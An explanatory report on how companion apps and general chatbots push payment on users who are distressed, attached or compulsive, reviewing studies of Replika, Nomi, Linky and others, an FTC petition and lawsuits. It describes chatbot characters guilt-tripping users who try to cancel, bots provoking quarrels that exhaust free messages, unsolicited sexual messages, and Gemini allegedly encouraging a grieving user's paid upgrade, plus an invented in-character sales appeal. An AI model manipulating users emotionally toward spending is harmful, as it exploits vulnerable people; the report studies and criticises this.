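# Monetization prompts during emotionally intense chatbot use and consumer protection law

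## What is a monetization prompt, and how does it end up in an emotional conversation?

A monetization prompt is any message, screen or chatbot reply that asks a user to pay, subscribe, upgrade, buy in-app currency or watch an advertisement to continue. These prompts appear in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use for homework, code and letters, and sometimes for comfort. They also appear in companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant. Most are as ordinary as a newspaper paywall. They become a consumer protection question when they reach someone who is upset, has grown attached to the bot, or is finding it hard to stop.

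### The market

Companion apps are a small but fast-growing business. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI Apps in APAC 2026 Report* (2026), they earned $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the first quarter of 2023. Revenue grew much faster than the number of users, so the average user now pays more. Digital Today, using Sensor Tower data, reported that revenue rose about 30 percent from the previous quarter, the fastest growth of any category of generative AI app. The money is spread over many products. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* counted almost 500 companion apps in the app stores. One of them, Linky, took in $700,000 from in-app purchases in a single month.

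ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, passed one billion monthly app users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). If only two percent used it for emotional support, they would equal the 20 million monthly users that Character.AI had in early 2025. The true share may be much higher. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) cites a global survey from June 2025 in which 70.5 percent of respondents had used AI for emotional support, and a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72 percent had tried an AI companion and a third used one for social purposes such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Neither survey shows how many people were in distress when a request for money appeared.

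### Why chatbots sell this way

Every reply costs the company money, because generating it requires running a large language model on expensive processors. Most users pay nothing, so the company has to recover the cost of everyone's conversations from the minority who subscribe, from sales of in-app currency and extras, or from advertisers.

Character.AI's revenue did not cover its computing costs in 2024 or 2025. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive described its finances in a court declaration. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures from the news site 404 Media. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Monthly revenue peaked at $2.8 million from subscriptions and $5.3 million from all sources.

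The subscription cost $9.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, which is also the source of the 20 million user figure. Computing in 2025 cost about 50 cents per user per month, so subscriptions alone would have covered it if roughly one user in twenty had subscribed. At $9.99 each, the best month's subscription revenue corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers, or one user in seventy. This estimate ignores discounts and app-store commissions, but neither is likely to close a gap that large.

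To cut costs, the company moved to cheaper processors and adapted freely available models instead of building its own, which reduced computing costs to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026. To raise revenue, it introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month within 13 months (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). That is nearly as much as subscriptions had earned at their peak, but it was not enough to cover the company's costs. Lawsuits and regulators added to its troubles, but the company told the court that its business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

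Chatbot companies in general face this cost pressure, but one failed company does not represent the whole industry. Larger firms can subsidize a chatbot for years with other income or investors' money. Free users who write for hours cost the most to serve, and they may also be the ones who most want to continue. A usage limit, which caps messages, time or access to a model, limits the cost of serving them and gives them a reason to pay.

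### Kinds of prompt

Most of the documented examples come from two studies from May 2026. Rauh and colleagues used five popular companion apps on Android phones in November 2025, before and after paying, and recorded what each app displayed. The second study, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), is a report by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. They compiled 37 questionable design patterns from earlier research and looked for examples in current chatbots.

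| Kind of prompt | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription offer | Replika keeps a banner on screen with the words "Unlock Replika Pro" | Joshi and colleagues |
| Usage-limit notice | ChatGPT counts down the messages left on its stronger model and suggests an upgrade "to keep the conversation going" | Joshi and colleagues |
| Paywall on a feature | Paradot announces that a character is forming memories; a user who taps to read them gets an upgrade pitch | Rauh and colleagues |
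| In-app currency | Linky offers random draws of collectible cards, which users pay for in the app's own currency | Rauh and colleagues |
| Advertisement | HiWaifu plays a full-screen video, which users cannot skip, every time they open a chat | Rauh and colleagues |
| Pitch by the bot | A Replika bot, after sending a blurred picture, mentioned upgrading "to the pro version together" | Joshi and colleagues |

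The categories overlap in practice. An offer of a more expensive plan or a paid extra to an existing user is an upsell, whether it appears as a banner, a limit notice or a line of dialogue. Linky gives out its free daily currency on the subscription screen, so users who come to collect the coins also see the subscription prices.

### Emotionally intense use

Emotionally intense use covers distress, strong attachment to the bot, and compulsive engagement. These often occur together, but not always, and a prompt may affect each one differently.

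Distress, attachment and compulsive use can occur separately. A man who opens ChatGPT for the first time on the night his father dies is distressed, but he has no bond with the product and may never use it for this purpose again. A woman who has chatted contentedly with the same Replika character every evening for two years is attached, but on most evenings she is not distressed. Someone who role-plays fantasy scenes until four in the morning, despite several attempts to cut down, is using the app compulsively, perhaps with a different character each night. Rauh and colleagues cite research on chatbot addiction that treats escapist role-play and simulated companions as separate types, which fits this division.

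People can become attached to chatbots that aren't companion apps. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a warm tone, one user quoted by Joshi and colleagues called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". Attachment is not in itself an injury, and a person may have good reasons to pay for a conversation they value. Some research that Joshi and colleagues review found that chatbots reduce loneliness, while other work found that extensive use deepens it.

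### What makes a pattern dark

Designers and regulators often discuss such prompts as dark patterns. The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that lead people to do things they did not mean to do. Researchers have since broadened the term in different ways. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) compared 19 definitions and found no element common to all of them. Eight required that the designer intended the effect. Some required deception, although many of the patterns listed under those definitions are truthful. Nagging, for instance, interrupts people repeatedly without telling them anything false.

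Mathur and colleagues proposed several ways of judging an interface, and the one most researchers care about is individual welfare. By this standard, a dark pattern is any interface that modifies a user's choices to benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare. The user can lose money, privacy, or time and attention. Rauh and colleagues adopted this definition for their study of companion apps, specifying that it also covers manipulation of the information a user receives and applies whatever the designer intended. Intent matters here because a chatbot's model can generate a manipulative sentence that no employee wrote.

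Mathur and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the definition. All marketing shapes preferences to some degree, and judging whether a prompt left a user worse off requires knowing what that person would otherwise have chosen and whether it would have been better for them. Michal Luria, who co-wrote the Center for Democracy and Technology report, gave a looser description to Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, as any interaction that "nudges the user in a particular direction that prioritizes company interest". That description would cover almost every subscribe button. Requiring a loss to the user keeps the term useful but leaves some hard cases. For example, the researchers who annotated the five companion apps disagreed about a character that thanked the user for a purchase.

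Legal definitions of dark patterns are narrower than those used by design researchers. Joshi and colleagues explain that the legal definitions focus on unfair or deceptive practices that induce a person to hand over something of value, usually money or data. Design researchers also count harms that build up slowly or are purely psychological, such as a growing reluctance to leave a conversation. A prompt can therefore meet the researchers' definition and still be lawful.

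### How a prompt meets an intense moment

The simplest way a monetization prompt ends up in an emotional conversation is by coincidence. A free plan allows a fixed number of messages, and the prompt appears when the user has sent them all. The limit applies regardless of what the messages contain, so the prompt can interrupt a confession or a request for a recipe. The timing is not quite random, though, because anyone who writes more when upset will reach the limit sooner on bad days.

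With an event trigger, developers attach an offer to a particular action, such as opening a chat or tapping a locked feature. Again the software needs no information about the user's state of mind. But companion apps often lock the things that attached users want most: a character's memories, photographs and voice. Offers triggered by trying to open these features therefore tend to appear when users feel curiosity or longing. Rauh and colleagues noted that pop-up advertisements often came just when a user was likely to be especially interested in the next screen.

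A prompt can also come from model output, when the bot itself makes the pitch during the conversation. In the Replika example in the table, the bot sent a user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user could not open them, the bot replied that there were no worries and that perhaps they would upgrade together someday. The example comes from an advocate's complaint that asked for an investigation of the company. A single exchange shows that such a pitch can occur, but not how often.

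Responsibility is harder to trace here than with a pop-up. A company may have scripted the line, instructed the model to mention the paid plan, or trained it on conversations that led to sales. Or the model may have produced the line without being told to, because it had learned to play an affectionate character and the paid version had come up. An outsider often cannot tell which. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of humanlike presentation in the five apps, and in 20 of those instances they could not determine how much of the wording came from the interface and how much from the model. Joshi and colleagues accept that some manipulative output is unintended, but they point out that its frequency varies by platform, which suggests that design choices account for much of it.

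A possible fourth route is deliberate targeting, in which a company detects distress in a user's messages and times an offer to match. Chatbots are well placed for this because people tell them directly how they feel. Joshi and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they had no evidence of any company doing it. Ordinary optimization could become hard to distinguish from targeting, however. Suppose a company trains software to time offers to maximize sales. If lonely people buy more readily late at night, the software could settle on late-night offers without anyone at the company deciding to exploit loneliness.

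### Two test prompts

Two invented prompts will serve as examples throughout the discussion of the evidence and the law. Both come from the same imaginary companion app and reach the same user, who is on the free plan. It is late in the evening, and she has just used the last message in her daily quota to write that her partner has left her. The price is the one Character.AI charged.

The plain limit notice appears as a system message, outside the character's speech:

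> You have used today's 50 free messages. Your messages reset at 6:00 a.m. To continue now, you can subscribe for $9.99 a month. The subscription renews monthly until you cancel.

The in-character sales appeal appears in the chat, under the character's name and picture:

> I don't want to lose you, not tonight, not when you're hurting like this. Please subscribe so we can stay together. It's only $9.99 a month.

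The user's situation and the price are the same in both cases. The notice gives her the facts she needs to decide, including that she can wait until morning for free, though it may still be a cruel moment to stop her. The sales appeal leaves out the reset time and the renewal, and it presents an ordinary overnight pause as the possible end of a relationship. It also portrays the software as afraid of losing her, and payment as the way to relieve that fear.

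Many prompts fall between the two. Replika's subscription screen, for instance, shows the company's offer with the companion's avatar in the background.

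## What do companion apps do to sell to attached users?

Companion apps charge for things that tend to matter more the longer a user has known a character, such as its memories and its status as a romantic partner. They place the offers in or near the conversation, often with the character in view. The most detailed record of these practices is a study of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi led by Rauh and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin. A petition to an American regulator, an analysis of user reviews and a taxonomy of dark patterns make further claims, based on weaker evidence, about matters the study could not observe.

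### How the researchers examined the five apps

The team started with more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customize a character in detail. Replika gives each user a single companion, an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish. Nomi also centers on one companion, though subscribers can create more. Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky offer catalogs of characters that other users have made. Linky also resembles a dating app, with messages from what appear to be other people.

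One researcher played the user and followed the same three-round script in every app. In the first round, the researcher opened an account and created a character. In the second, the researcher sent a few messages and tapped through every menu, shop and game without paying. In the third, the researcher made a small purchase of in-app currency, bought a subscription, explored the features it unlocked and went through the steps for cancelling it. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived and what the character wrote afterwards. Two researchers independently annotated each app's recordings from the second and third rounds, then met to compare notes.

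They recorded 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 involved information the user needed that was unclear, missing, late, misleading or false. Another 100 concerned how an app presented choices. Just over half of those gave one option more prominence than another, typically with a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining. The remaining 89 fitted neither group.

| App | Information | Choices | Other | Total |
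|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

These totals do not rank the apps by harm, because a small close button counts as much as a false statement and an app with more screens gives annotators more to find. The individual findings can be more informative. Replika, for instance, accounted for five of the seven statements that the annotators judged obviously false.

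The annotators still disagreed about 23 of the 276 after comparing notes. Disagreements were most common in the "other" group, at 12 percent, partly because annotators used it to record things they were unsure about. Much of the disagreement was over how far a tactic, such as an advertisement or a reward for inviting a friend, could go before it became manipulation rather than marketing, even when annotators agreed on what it did. Any regulator that adopted a similar definition would face the same difficulty.

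### Showing the price late

All five apps delayed or obscured information about what cost money. HiWaifu listed some features as free but put their limits in small print. HiWaifu and Nomi made subscriber-only features look available to everyone until the user tapped one. The researchers could not find a clear explanation in Nomi or Replika of what a subscription would unlock.

Many apps delay showing the price, but the delay has particular force when the locked feature is about the user. Paradot shows the price only after announcing that the character is forming memories. An attached user may find it much harder to ignore a lock on what a companion supposedly remembers about them than a photo editor's lock on a filter they have never needed.

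The apps also made large promises about what payment would do for the relationship. Paradot advertised a companion that was "smarter, more emotionally aware" after an upgrade. According to Protect Young Eyes, a group that reviews apps for parents, users of Replika's mobile version could pay $1 for 100 messages, or $2 for 300, to help the character "better read and respond to your emotions". Someone who sent 100 messages a night would spend about $20 a month at the cheaper rate, twice the price of a Character.AI subscription.

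It is doubtful that paying delivers the promised improvement. Rauh and colleagues found that the pictures they generated were worse than those the apps displayed, and that some characters mixed up who was speaking. They call this assessment preliminary because they did not test the underlying models systematically. But users have no good way to check a promise of greater emotional awareness before paying for it.

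### The character's part in the sale

Replika's companion appears behind the subscription screen and expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. The annotators understandably disagreed over a character's thanks for a purchase. Shop assistants thank customers too, and a user who enjoys dressing an avatar may enjoy the thanks as part of the game. But with a companion, the user appears to be giving a present to a friend, while the money goes to the company.

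The characters also often expressed vulnerability and longing from the first conversation, before a real user would have had time to form much of a bond. The researchers then told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Linky's character asked, "Why would you do that?" Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel "our chats". Nomi's objected most strongly, saying "Wait, please don't go!" and telling the user how much it would miss them. HiWaifu's replied slightly reproachfully but walked off, and Paradot's sent a picture of a blank face with no text.

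Nomi's reply comes close to the in-character sales appeal. It doesn't mention a price, but it treats cancelling a paid service as ending a friendship. This is more troubling because the researchers found that four of the apps (all but Nomi) did not explain clearly how to unsubscribe, and a user who can't find the instructions may well mention cancelling to the character. Still, these are single replies, and the same app could answer differently another time.

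Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) saw similar behavior elsewhere when they walked through companion apps to catalog a wide range of risks for *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*. Joshi and colleagues reproduce two of their examples. In an app named Cute AI, the character pleaded with the user to stay and not to "leave cruelly". Kindroid set up social media profiles for its characters and let premium users post on them in the character's name. The Cute AI character asked for time rather than money, as do the characters in most of the manipulative farewells that researchers have measured. Kindroid's feature is a paid product that extends the relationship beyond the app.

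### Levels, coins and random draws

Linky, Paradot and Replika score the user's relationship with a character. In Paradot, users earn "relationship points" that raise their level with a character, and higher levels can unlock features such as greater "intimacy". All three apps give users in-app currency for opening the app each day. Joshi and colleagues also show a Replika "streak" that rewards a user for logging in every day for a week.

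Linky and Paradot give users coins for switching on notifications, which can reach users when they are not using the app. Linky then sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and did not make clear which came from other people and which from AI characters. To turn them off, users had to find at least four settings on two different screens.

All five apps have an in-app currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending. It also leaves them with leftover coins. If coins come in packs of 100 and an outfit costs 80, the buyer has 20 left, which are worthless outside the app and too few for another outfit. The easiest way to avoid wasting them is to buy more. The currency pays for clothes, furniture, and more or better AI-generated content. In Paradot it also pays for changes to a character's appearance, and white skin tones cost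 the most.

Linky comes closest to gambling. It offers random draws of collectible cards, a model called "gacha" after Japanese vending machines that dispense surprise toys. Some cards are rarer than others, so a user may have to pay many times to get a particular one. The app's game center also includes slot machines. The annotators disagreed about whether offering gacha draws without a warning was itself a dark pattern.

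Rauh and colleagues argue that the levels turn attachment into a system of incentives ultimately meant to produce revenue. The design supports that reading, since many of the same actions advance both the relationship and the user's progress through the shop. Their method could not show whether users with high scores spend more. That would take purchase records or an experiment that gave levels to only some users.

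### What users complained about

To see whether ordinary users noticed the same things, the team collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps, posted between April 2025 and April 2026. They searched the 4,432 reviews with three stars or fewer for dark patterns. They wrote a model complaint for each kind of behavior, used software to find the 20 most similar reviews for each app, and read those to check which ones described that behavior.

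On average, about six of the 20 did so for each of the two main groups of dark patterns, compared with almost 14 for crashes, forgetfulness and other performance problems. One Replika user found the subscription too expensive and complained that "you don't even get to see what's available". A Nomi user reported paying for a subscription and still being unable to use what it should have included.

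The reviews confirm that real customers ran into some of the problems the annotators recorded. They do not show how common those problems are, because the researchers looked only at the closest matches. The low numbers also do not show that the apps avoid these problems, because people rarely use phrases like "choice architecture" in a review, and users misled by a design may not know there is anything to report. Some performance complaints concerned the relationship itself. Several reviewers were upset that a character had forgotten what they had told it, and companies in this market charge for memory.

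### What a new account leaves out

The script covered the first days of use, and its screens are worth documenting because everyone who becomes attached to one of these apps goes through that stage. But the researcher playing the user was not attached to a character or in distress, and sent few messages. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that short recordings cannot capture what emerges over longer use, including the higher relationship levels and how memory works once there is a lot to remember.

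A new account cannot show how offers change over several months. They might become more frequent or more personal as the company gathers a long history of conversations to draw on, or rarer because a subscriber has less left to buy. The researchers also set up the account as a man looking for a female character, and other users may have seen different content. The findings date from November 2025, in a market where apps change constantly and popular ones often shut down.

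### The petition against Replika

In January 2025, three advocacy groups made more direct allegations about emotional moments in a petition to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. The Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company that owns Replika. Anyone can file such a petition, so it contains the groups' own claims and evidence, which the FTC has not necessarily checked.

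Encode described the legal basis of the complaint as the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's summary, *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, the groups alleged that Luka's advertising promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated scientific research and used testimonials from people who did not exist. They also argued that the product's humanlike design deceives users into unhealthy attachments, which then cause financial, social and psychological harm. On this view, a sales prompt is harmful partly because of the relationship the company has already built with the user.

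Two of the allegations reported in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) concern monetization prompts directly. One is that a Replika bot sends a blurred "romantic" picture, and tapping it opens a pop-up for the paid version. The other is that bots bring up the upgrade during especially emotional or sexually charged parts of a conversation.

The company's documentation supports part of the first allegation. Replika's help page lists "unblurred messages and photos" among the benefits of its Pro subscription, along with the option to make the companion a romantic partner. The company therefore chose to blur pictures and charge for removing the blur. The example of a bot suggesting that it and the user might upgrade "together" is less well supported, since the petition is its only source.

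The allegation about timing is more serious and harder to assess. Event triggers may explain part of it, since users will reach the paywall on romantic features more often in romantic conversations than in other ones. An upgrade offer in the middle of a conversation about grief would be harder to explain this way. But showing that users see more offers at emotional moments would require counting the offers in calm conversations too, which a collection of striking examples doesn't do.

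Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had told the *Washington Post* in response to earlier criticism of the bots' behavior that a company cannot anticipate everything people say in chat, and that the technology had improved. Her point about unpredictability is reasonable, but it does not explain the paywall, which the company designed.

The petition's political prospects were uncertain. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's new chairman, had written in 2024 that regulators "should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". The agency nevertheless opened a wider inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they monetize user engagement and how they process what users write (FTC, 2025). The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) welcomed the orders as a first step.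 The orders are not charges, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that a study of this type is separate from a law enforcement investigation.

### Reviews that describe unwanted sexual messages

Another 2025 study examined a much larger set of Replika reviews. *Replika AI Chatbot allegedly engages in sexual harassment, including toward minors* (Turney, 2025) reports that the researchers used more than 150,000 American Google Play reviews and found about 800 cases in which users said the bot had introduced unwanted sexual content, behaved in a "predatory" way or ignored requests to stop.

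That is roughly one case for every 190 reviews, but it is not an estimate of how many users experienced this, because most people never write a review and those who do are often unusually pleased or angry. Still, the complaint was far from isolated. The researchers noted that it came particularly from people who wanted a platonic or therapeutic companion, so the bot was pushing a romantic product at some of the users least likely to have asked for one.

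BroBible's *'Emotional Companion' AI Chatbot Accused Of Sexually Harassing Users, Including Minors* reports that researchers suggested the business model could be giving the AI an incentive that makes the harassment worse, since romantic and sexual role-play are paid features. This is plausible, but the same messages could come from a model that learned to flirt from its training data without learning when to stop. The incentive would be the more likely explanation if bots made more sexual advances to users who had not yet subscribed than to those who had.

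*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, draws on more recent testing and describes Replika as having strong guardrails but still fostering dependency. The reviews may describe older versions of the app, so they do not necessarily contradict this. BEUC's description suggests that users can remain attached to a bot even when the company restricts what it says. Attachment to the romantic features can also give a company power over its users, and Rauh and colleagues point to the distress that followed when Replika removed erotic role-play.

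### A taxonomy of sales tactics

Joshi and colleagues started their taxonomy with tactics known from shopping sites, games and social networks rather than with particular apps. One of their five categories, "Incentivized and Coercive Monetization", covers the tactics below.

| Tactic | What it would involve in a chatbot | What the authors found |
|---|---|---|
| Pressured selling | Persistent offers to upgrade | Replika's upgrade banner |
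| Fake social proof | Exaggerated claims about other users | Replika's claim that "millions" have met AI soulmates, when 10 million people had joined in total |
| Underpowered free version, or teasers | A weaker free product that pushes users to pay | ChatGPT's count of remaining messages on its stronger model |
| Bait and switch | An attractive offer that turns out to require payment | Replika's blurred selfies, from the petition |
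| Sneaky purchases and disguised ads | Hidden charges, or recommendations without a clear sponsorship label | Product suggestions in ChatGPT with an unclear basis, but no hidden purchases |
| Preventing price comparison | Confusing bundles and subscription tiers | A theoretical possibility |
| Payment to avoid a loss | A threat to delete memories or a character unless the user pays | Not yet observed in chatbots |

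The list therefore mixes current practice with warnings about what might come, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also cautions that its examples of chatbot output show how a pattern can appear, and that another user might get a different reply.

The final tactic would be the most powerful against users with a long attachment, because it would charge them to keep a companion they already have instead of selling them something new, as ordinary upgrades do. The in-character sales appeal also relies on the fear of losing the companion.

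Prompts on the list don't necessarily harm anyone. ChatGPT's message count is listed as a teaser, but people may prefer a countdown to being cut off without warning. The plain limit notice could fall under the same heading just because it mentions a subscription. Joshi and colleagues recognize that context matters and that users may want some of the designs they describe. But they say companies should entirely avoid chatbots that play on users' emotions. The in-character sales appeal would fall into that category.

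They take the same strict view of "targeting users when vulnerable", such as by showing advertisements to people with low self-esteem. This is the tactic they had no evidence anyone used. Their report cites the Replika petition, so they evidently did not regard its allegations as proof of targeting. But they worked from published research, public examples and their own trials of chatbots, which would probably not reveal a targeting system even if a company had one.

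### What an outsider can learn about intent

Some of the researchers who studied the five apps have since drawn a stronger conclusion about motives in *AI Companions*, a July 2026 policy brief from the AI Accountability Lab. They argue that using designs already known to be manipulative is a sufficient sign that the designer meant to increase spending, engagement and disclosure, though they concede that it is hard to confirm how far the designs succeed in manipulating people.

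Fixed parts of an app, such as an avatar on the subscription screen or blurred content that users must pay to see, show that the company intended to sell and chose to use the character to do it. They do not show that anyone meant to reach people in distress or knew that the offers were hurting them. A designer may have copied a competitor's layout, or kept whichever version of a button sold more subscriptions without asking who was buying.

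The argument is weaker for lines a model writes during a conversation. Joshi and colleagues note that fine-tuning, the further training companies use to adjust a model's behavior, does not always work as intended, so manipulative replies can persist even when a company is trying to remove them. It matters whether the company knew about such replies and left them in place or had never seen them, but a screenshot does not show which.

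Outsiders could test for targeting more directly than these studies did. They could create pairs of accounts that send the same number of messages at the same times, with one account in each pair writing about a breakup and the other about a film. If the breakup accounts regularly received offers sooner or more often, the content of the messages would be affecting the sales prompts. The test would need many pairs because chatbot replies vary by chance, and it would have to run for months to cover long-term users. Even a clear result would not show whether an employee planned the difference or software produced it while maximizing sales.

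Answering that last question requires internal records, such as the instructions a company gives its model, the rules that trigger offers, the results of its sales experiments and what employees wrote about them. Auditors cannot demand these records, but the FTC can demand documents in a study like the one it began in 2025. According to DLA Piper, it can go to federal court if a company does not comply.

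## What happens when a usage limit stops someone who is distressed or cannot stop?

A usage limit depends only on the number of messages, so people who write more when they are upset can reach it mostly at those times. The notice that they have reached the limit often includes an option to pay.

### How an equal cap falls unequally

Suppose a companion app allows free users 40 messages an evening. Over a month, one user wants to send 15 messages on each of 25 calm evenings and 60 on each of 5 distressed evenings.

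| | Calm evenings | Distressed evenings | Whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Messages she wants to send | 375 | 300 | 675 |
| Messages the cap blocks | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Limit notices she sees | 0 | 5 | 5 |

She is distressed on 17 percent of evenings in the month. Those evenings account for 44 percent of the messages she wants to send and all of the limit notices she receives. If each notice includes a subscription offer, she gets five offers a month, all while she is distressed. An auditor reading the app's code would still find a rule that applies the same way every evening.

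The result depends on the size of the cap and the period it covers. With a cap of 10 messages an evening, she would see a notice every evening, and only 17 percent of the notices would fall on bad evenings. With a cap of 60, she would see none. If the company offered 1,200 messages a month instead of 40 an evening, the cap would never stop her, although the total allowance is the same. A user who sends fewer messages when unhappy would get the notices on good evenings instead. A company could check its own logs to find out which pattern is more common.

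### Arguments that use up free messages

The bot also influences how much the user writes, which the example leaves out. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions ended nearly every turn with a follow-up question. When one man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, it asked him to say more about how he was feeling. On an app that limits messages, each answer to such a question counts toward the limit.

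One participant, a 23-year-old woman who used an app called BIMOBIMO, connected this directly to payment. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her, and she had to make an effort to win him back. The app gave her a limited number of free messages a day, but "when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast", she said, and then she had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker present her account among cases of companions starting quarrels, but she does not say in the quoted remarks who started hers.

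*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a related workshop paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, calls this behavior "baiting". It is one of seven interface patterns the paper describes that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest rather than their own. A bot invents a grievance, for instance by accusing the user of not really loving it. The user wants to answer the accusation and repair the relationship, which takes many messages. A paywall then stops the conversation before the quarrel is over, and the user has to pay or watch advertisements to resolve it.

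The paper supports the last step by quoting a user about free messages running out during arguments. The quote is almost identical to the BIMOBIMO user's remark, and the paper appears to draw on the same interviews, so both probably come from the same woman.

She reports that quarrels led to a paywall on one app, but her report cannot show how often this happens or that the company wanted it to. As with the unwanted sexual messages in the Replika reviews, a sales motive would be the more likely explanation if the bot started more arguments with free users than with subscribers, or started more as the quota ran down. Chen and Hiniker also caution that they saw only the excerpts participants chose to share, and that some participants had posted publicly about their relationships and may not be typical.

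Payment alone is a poor sign of harm. Another participant, a 20-year-old Kindroid user, felt understood because his companion described being autistic, as he was, and he thought the $40 was worth it because the conversations helped his mental health. He had also wanted to leave Kindroid but couldn't stick to the decision.

### What ChatGPT's limits do now

Limits in general-purpose chatbots change often. Earlier in 2026, according to Alphr's *Understanding ChatGPT Generation Limits*, free ChatGPT users could send 10 messages to the GPT-5.5 model before the service switched them to a smaller one until the limit reset. Joshi and colleagues recorded a message countdown for this kind of limit in May.

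By December 2026, OpenAI had removed the cap on ordinary text conversation for free users. Its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* promises unlimited everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse. Image creation, file uploads and data analysis still have separate limits. When users reach one, ChatGPT tells them when they can try again and may offer an upgrade, which resets the limits immediately. In July, OpenAI's example of such a notice had a "Get Plus" button, and voice conversation also had its own limit then. Unlimited text removes the most obvious way for a monetization prompt to interrupt someone typing about a breakup.

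However, a single conversation can still fill up, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, including both the user's messages and its own replies. When that happens, the notice may offer an upgrade that lets the user continue in the same chat. Free users can start a new chat immediately, sometimes with a summary of the old one, although OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details. Switching chats matters little to someone planning a holiday, but someone who has spent weeks describing a bereavement in one conversation may feel that the new chat no longer knows them. The offer to continue is therefore most valuable to users who have confided a great deal.

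Free users who turn off advertising get fewer messages and lose access to some tools, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. When they reach a limit, they may see a banner with options to upgrade or show ads. Both options are monetization prompts under the definition used here.

Paying subscribers can still face limits. OpenAI varies the allowance for some models by price even among its expensive Pro plans, so a subscriber who reaches a limit may have a more expensive plan to consider. A company can also change what a subscription includes. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* reports a proposed class action by two customers of the AI search company Perplexity, who allege that it sharply reduced its service partway through fixed-term subscriptions without telling them.

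A limit that moves people to a weaker model raises a separate safety problem. The Washington Times (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* in which psychiatrists gave several versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make, and 79 comparable statements from people without it. All the versions often responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements, and the free one was the most likely to affirm unstable thinking. The study did not test what happens when a cap changes the model during a conversation. But if cheaper models handle delusions worse, such a switch could give a user worse answers during a crisis while better ones were available for a fee.

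### Paying for a closer companion

Jonathan Gavalas's upgrade is the best-documented one by a user in serious trouble, though it did not involve a usage limit. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026 over Jonathan's death at age 36. Joel alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew Jonathan into escalating delusions that ended in his suicide (Fortune, 2026).

Jonathan Gavalas was going through a difficult divorce and had no documented history of mental illness, according to IBTimes UK. He first used Gemini for everyday tasks such as shopping and planning trips. The Miami Herald's account of what followed is based on the complaint. On August 12, 2025, he tried Gemini Live, a voice feature that responds to emotion in the user's speech, and told it that it was "way too real". The next day, Google introduced a feature that let Gemini remember past conversations. On August 15, he upgraded to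 Google AI Ultra, which gave him access to the company's most advanced model.

The complaint alleges that he asked Gemini about upgrading for "true AI companionship" and that Gemini encouraged him. It alleges that the chatbot afterwards called him "my king" and spoke to him as though they were a couple.

If the complaint is accurate, he raised the subject himself, and Gemini's fault was recommending a purchase that a careful human assistant might have questioned. He was distressed by the divorce and apparently fascinated by the voice, but he may not have been delusional when he paid, because the published accounts place most of the delusional episodes after the upgrade. The Miami Herald notes that the complaint does not include full transcripts, so it is hard to tell whether Gemini gave a routine product answer or went along with the idea that more money would buy a real companion.

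Reports of compulsive spending are even thinner. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions an anonymous woman whose husband had paid $10,000 inside an app to please a virtual girlfriend. The sum suggests a problem, but it doesn't show whether he was distressed, unable to stop, or spending money he could afford on something his wife disliked. Hiniker and colleagues quote a user who seemed aware of the pull to resubscribe and resented it, telling ChatGPT, "i hate how you frickin seduce me into thinking of resubscribing to you."

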